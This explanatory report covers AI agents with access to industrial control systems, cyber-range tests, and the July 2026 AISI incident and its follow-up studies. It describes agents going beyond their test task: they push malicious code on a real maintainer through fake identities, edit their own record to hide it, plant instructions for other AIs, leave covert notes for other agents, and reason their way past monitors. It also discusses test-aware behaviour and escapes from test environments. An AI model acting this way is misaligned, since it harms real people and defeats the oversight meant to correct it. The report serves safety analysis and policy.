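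Security executives were more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over their company's office computers. 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time, and 38% to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups answered different questions. SANS says the executive sample was smaller but doesn't give its size.

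Practice would settle much of this uncertainty, but only 29% of organisations test their recovery plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Exercises often leave out the people who would do the work. Executives reported that 83% of their exercises require IT security staff, while 58% require plant managers and front-line operators.

Very few people may also have this knowledge. In the main survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Seven companies sponsored the research, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. They benefit from alarming results, but a finding about too little manual practice does little to promote their products.

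AI could make the shortage worse. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. If an agent runs a treatment plant well for five years, the plant's operators will have had little reason to adjust anything themselves, and new recruits may never have done so. The FBI and the EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and to test their backups and standby equipment routinely. A small utility that follows this advice must pay staff to practise work that a computer already does faster.

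The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that keeping essential services running during an attack should be a central aim of American policy on AI security. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

### The argument over removing gates

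The usual reasons for removing approval steps are speed, cost and human error, but speed is often not essential. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of the deployed systems that reported a limit on response time, or reported having none, could take minutes or longer to respond. For many of these, a short wait for approval would do little harm. If a decision must be made within seconds, as when a machine overheats, a person can't usefully approve it, and conventional automatic protection is the better choice.

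The staff time it takes is a stronger argument against requiring a person's approval. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check submitted about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. A town with two public works employees can't keep one on duty all night to approve an agent's requests. There, the realistic alternative to an unsupervised agent is probably a simple controller that follows a fixed schedule.

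People also make mistakes that software would avoid. An employee in Hawaii sent a false missile warning in 2018, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that an automated check would have blocked. A human approval step that adds delay without catching errors is worse than none, because everyone assumes that somebody is checking.

One reason to keep requiring human approval is that agents sharing a model could make the same mistake at hundreds of plants on the same day, while a tired operator makes a mistake at only one. An automated check helps less if it uses a similar model and misses the same errors. Operators at different plants have different habits and knowledge, so some would probably notice the mistake. People also have to take over when the automation fails, which they can do only if they have stayed involved.

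Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Its evidence supports that conclusion for programming but doesn't justify removing approval for rare actions that are hard to undo. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

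A water utility could let an agent start and stop pumps within limits that the controller enforces. An operator would have to approve any change to those limits and any irreversible action, and changing the controller's program would require a key. If about 0.8% of the agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight, few enough for an operator to read properly. The rate at a utility could be much higher, because a utility cannot take back water it has released. The engineers would also have to identify the dangerous actions correctly in advance.

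## What tests and incidents show about AI agents with this access

A utility limits what its agent can do because the agent might be able to move through an industrial network, and might try to do so without instructions. Tests in 2026 produced evidence of both, though the agents that ignored their limits were targeting software and people rather than industrial equipment.

### A simulated plant with no defenders

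The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Stein works, tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble real ones. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Another, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

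In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It could not complete Cooling Tower. However, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure says little about its ability to handle industrial equipment. In May a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

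The improvement took less time than these dates suggest. Anthropic had already given the newer version to selected organisations on 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's first test had used an earlier, considerably weaker version. Ten attempts also give only a rough success rate, since a model that completes 3 of 10 could have a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

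Neither range had security staff, and both had few of the defensive tools that a large company would use. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a good security team might respond to an early alert by disconnecting the intruder. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add active defences to future ranges.

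Cooling Tower's lack of defenders matters less for small utilities, because many of them have no defenders either. It is probably a better guide to what an agent could do in a town like Braham than at a large power company, if the agent could get into the network.

Results for later models are scarce. In June Epoch AI reported that every other model had failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower. Epoch expected Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released, to be modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. There seems to be no public Cooling Tower result for newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

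In July AISI found that a model anyone can download trailed the best models by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. Downloadable models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. If the gap is still four to seven months, a downloadable model could match Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower by about the end of 2026. Its developer could not withdraw it or monitor how people used it.

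### Booz Allen's laboratory

In October 2026 Booz Allen, an American government contractor, reported that AI models had met every objective in eight test scenarios in its isolated laboratory and moved physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models started from a breach at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) describes the 16 minutes as including the manipulation of equipment, so it is unclear whether that time covers only reaching the network or also moving equipment.

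The models had not seen the systems before, but they adapted when something blocked them, which may matter more than their speed. Until recently, an attacker who wanted to do this usually needed an engineer who knew the equipment.

Booz Allen sells protection against such attacks. *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the firm put an AI product for detecting threats on general sale in July. ExecutiveBiz reports that it launched another product, which lures attacking agents towards decoys, alongside a report on AI threats. In that report, the firm called for enforceable deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to prove they are ready for AI attacks, which would bring it customers. The firm's commercial interest doesn't make the laboratory result false, but the firm also designed the test, and a perfect score may mean that the scenarios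 were too easy to reveal where the models fail.

The laboratory test also left out much of what limited the harm in Minnesota. Timing began after somebody had breached the outer defences. The test rig had no water tower to keep a town supplied during repairs, and no crew to drive out and run the pumps by hand. The test is good evidence that models can find industrial equipment and make it move, but it can't show how long the public would go without a service.

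### Nineteen actions that nobody asked for

The agents in those tests attacked because researchers had told them to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, during another evaluation in late July 2026, agents went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations.

AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the challenge 122 times across two such networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public can't use the models in this configuration.

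| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The other five models never did, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so their results are limited evidence that they would stay in bounds.

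In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, a supply-chain attack that would have spread the code to the software's users. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

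Agents also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other people's AI assistants to find. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used accounts the first agent had left behind.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within about an hour. Although AISI specialises in testing dangerous AI, it took up to three days to notice the actions because it had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

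The way AISI set up the task partly explains this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI also gave no instruction to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought one necessary. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

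The agents misused internet access that AISI had given them, and the institute stresses that none escaped from its test environment. Making the test machines harder to escape from would not have prevented the misuse while the agents had that access.

A human maintainer had to approve the code, which prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer could read it, had no deadline and could reject it. Separately, a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

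### Knowing that an attack is wrong

At first AISI could not tell whether the agent understood that its targets were real. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The researchers took one of these summaries and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm anyone and whether it was allowed.

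With about four additions to its notes, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An owner would normally give such an order directly, which might work better than putting it in the agent's notes. By then, the notes also contained contradictory statements. Still, an order that fails about one time in eight is a poor safeguard for anything important.

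Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In one example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. Depending on the model, agents considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

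Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead monitoring software that reads an agent's reasoning. The software may raise no alarm if it finds a plausible explanation of why nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues report that this would probably have happened in an earlier incident at Anthropic.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in July to be severe overreach and dishonesty. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may more often recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think this recognition may explain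 part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that showed no such gap. If so, its good behaviour might not carry over to a real plant, where nothing looks like a test.

Newer models don't always behave better. In a fully simulated evaluation, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

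The most useful finding for anyone thinking of connecting an agent to equipment is that an agent's actions can differ from its answers. An agent may correctly explain that it must not open a certain valve and then open it during a long, difficult task. It is safer for the owner to withhold the access needed to open the valve than to rely on the agent's answer.

### How common such incidents are

Several other companies had similar incidents that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers told the press that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes were possible. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a framework for reporting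 them, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

Anthropic has published the largest search for such cases. It first examined about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth incident was in records that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this second search found nothing else as serious.

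The search makes thousands of undiscovered cases at Anthropic seem unlikely, but it provides no evidence about other companies. It also relied on Claude to judge other Claude models' behaviour, and a reviewer with the same blind spots could accept the same bad excuses.

In these four incidents, unlike the one at AISI, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude had better grounds for thinking its targets were fictional, and the people running the tests made the more basic mistake. An industrial company could make the same mistake by connecting a test agent to its live equipment instead of to a simulator.

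All of these incidents happened during tests, many of them with safeguards switched off. In its report on the July incident, AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But it warns that harm may come from capable agents with privileged access doing more than their owners authorised, as well as from criminals misusing public models.

### What the US government advised

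In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards published guidance on containing agents during tests. The agencies recommend technical controls on the test environment, monitoring tools outside it and a policy on when to shut down a model or a test. They also advise testers to look for ways agents could secretly leave notes for one another, as agents did in the July incident. They recommend that companies invite independent auditors to check these measures and that senior executives help decide when to pause or restart a project.

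The agencies warn companies not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. Following the guidance would therefore be a large change. It is voluntary, and hiring enough people to check even a small share of the records would be expensive.

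NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with a rogue agent, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

In November CISA judged that AI agents controlled by attackers add speed and scale, not new tactics. It reported intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and called for tighter access controls and advance authorisation, according to Eddy (2026) in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Advance authorisation presumably means that staff could disconnect a system without waiting for a manager's approval. If an intruder can reach the controls in 16 minutes, an approval step that usually protects a plant could delay its defence.

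The other evidence from real attacks is still thin, but it fits CISA's view. US agencies reported AI-assisted probing of industrial controllers in August, and the security company Dragos confirmed that someone had used commercial AI models against a Mexican water utility's control systems, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*. If the tactics really are familiar, ordinary precautions such as disconnecting controllers from the internet should work against agents too, though owners would have less time to take them.

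### The argument from access to catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe point out that companies are giving capable agents access to more and more systems, and that many of these agents run on the same few models. A shared flaw could make them fail at thousands of sites on the same day, or one attacker could direct many of them at once. Either could do damage faster than people could respond. The six national agencies that advised caution with agents in 2026 named cascading failures as one of five kinds of risk, according to Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*. In a paper on robots, RAND says millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI, though it thinks existing good practice could reduce the risk.

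Several things would all have to happen, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others:

| What would have to happen | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can reach many important systems | Fast growth in agents' tools; single companies with remote access to gigawatts of solar power | Few public tools for industry; some plants accept no outside commands |
| They can operate what they reach | Cooling Tower; Booz Allen's laboratory | No active defenders in Cooling Tower; Booz Allen sells defences |
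| Some act against their owners' wishes | The July 2026 incident and later simulations | Filters switched off; no clear sign of it outside tests |
| Many do so at once | Many agents share a few models | No known case in industry; plants differ in equipment and limits |
| People respond too late | AISI took up to three days to notice | Braham restarted its plant within 90 minutes |
| The harm spreads and lasts | Few companies are sure they could run by hand for two days | Most past attacks caused local outages lasting hours |

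Sceptics argue that damaging a plant takes detailed knowledge of it. Stuxnet's developers needed such knowledge, and Triton's attackers apparently made an error that shut the plant down safely. Booz Allen's test weakens this objection, since its models coped with unfamiliar systems. But stopping a pump takes much less knowledge than making a chemical plant explode despite its safety system, so agents could probably cause widespread outages well before they could reliably cause disasters at individual plants.

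The sceptics' second point, that outages are local and people recover from them by hand, fairly describes the past but depends on failures happening separately. Suppose 1,000 water utilities each use an agent that has a 1% chance per year of stopping the plant. If the failures are independent, about ten plants stop in a typical year, usually on different days, and each can get help from its neighbours. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 plants stop together, and otherwise none do.

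Both cases average ten failures a year, but the second is far more dangerous. It would also look safer for a long time, because the chance of ten years without a failure is about 90% (0.99 to the power of 10). A good safety record, including the one agents have in industry so far, is therefore weak evidence about failures of this kind.

Suppose all 1,000 plants do stop, and 50 outside crews can each restart two a day. Restarting them all would take ten days. If every town had two days of water in its tower, as Braham usually does, the crews would reach about 200 towns in time. The other 800 would depend on their own staff, and few respondents to the SANS survey were sure they could run their operations by hand for more than two days. The crew numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters so much how many people can run a plant without its computers.

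Real correlated failures have been less severe than this. Nearly all the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed in 2024 were working again within a week or so. A shared fault in industrial agents might similarly cause about a week of disruption, but the damage could be much worse if an attacker, or the agents themselves, kept undoing the repairs. In finance, the equivalent would be a bank run by AI agents.

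### What RAND thought extinction would take

RAND's 2025 study considered a much more extreme outcome, human extinction. Vermeer's team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human existence. Vermeer summarised this sceptical view in Scientific American, writing that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out. The team's findings supported the hypothesis only in part.

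| Scenario | What an AI would need to control | What RAND concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Nuclear weapons, or the information that leads people to launch them | A cataclysm, but no plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Human helpers or capable robots, and a way to reach isolated survivors | Unclear how likely, but not something RAND could rule out |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Chemical manufacturing on a huge scale, hidden from inspectors | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would bring it about |

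The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) and Vermeer's article describe the study. In every scenario the AI would need deep access to physical systems that are among the hardest to reach. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Chemical plants have safety systems and staff who would notice if production changed. A browser and a payment card are far from enough for an agent to control nuclear weapons or a chemical plant.

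Vermeer also says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to aim at extinction and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. In the July incident, an agent deceived people without instructions to do so, which is evidence that deception can emerge in pursuit of an ordinary goal. But the agent was trying to finish a test, it operated for at most a few days, and the maintainer it tried to deceive recognized the deception, so the incident provides almost no evidence about an AI that aims at extinction.

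Perhaps the strongest sceptical argument is that AI needs people. According to RAND, if a pandemic killed most of the population, the power stations and data centres that AI runs on would almost certainly stop. An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep its maintainers alive, at least until robots could replace them. RAND's later warning about robots suggests that this protection may weaken.

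The protection is also limited to an AI that has aims of its own and needs to keep running to achieve them. It wouldn't restrain a person who directs agents in a war, or prevent an accident in which agents shut down the power supply that keeps them working. Either could kill many people without coming close to human extinction.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities his team identified, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather support AI safety research, reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals and improve monitoring for pandemics, which would make these disasters harder for an AI or a person to cause.
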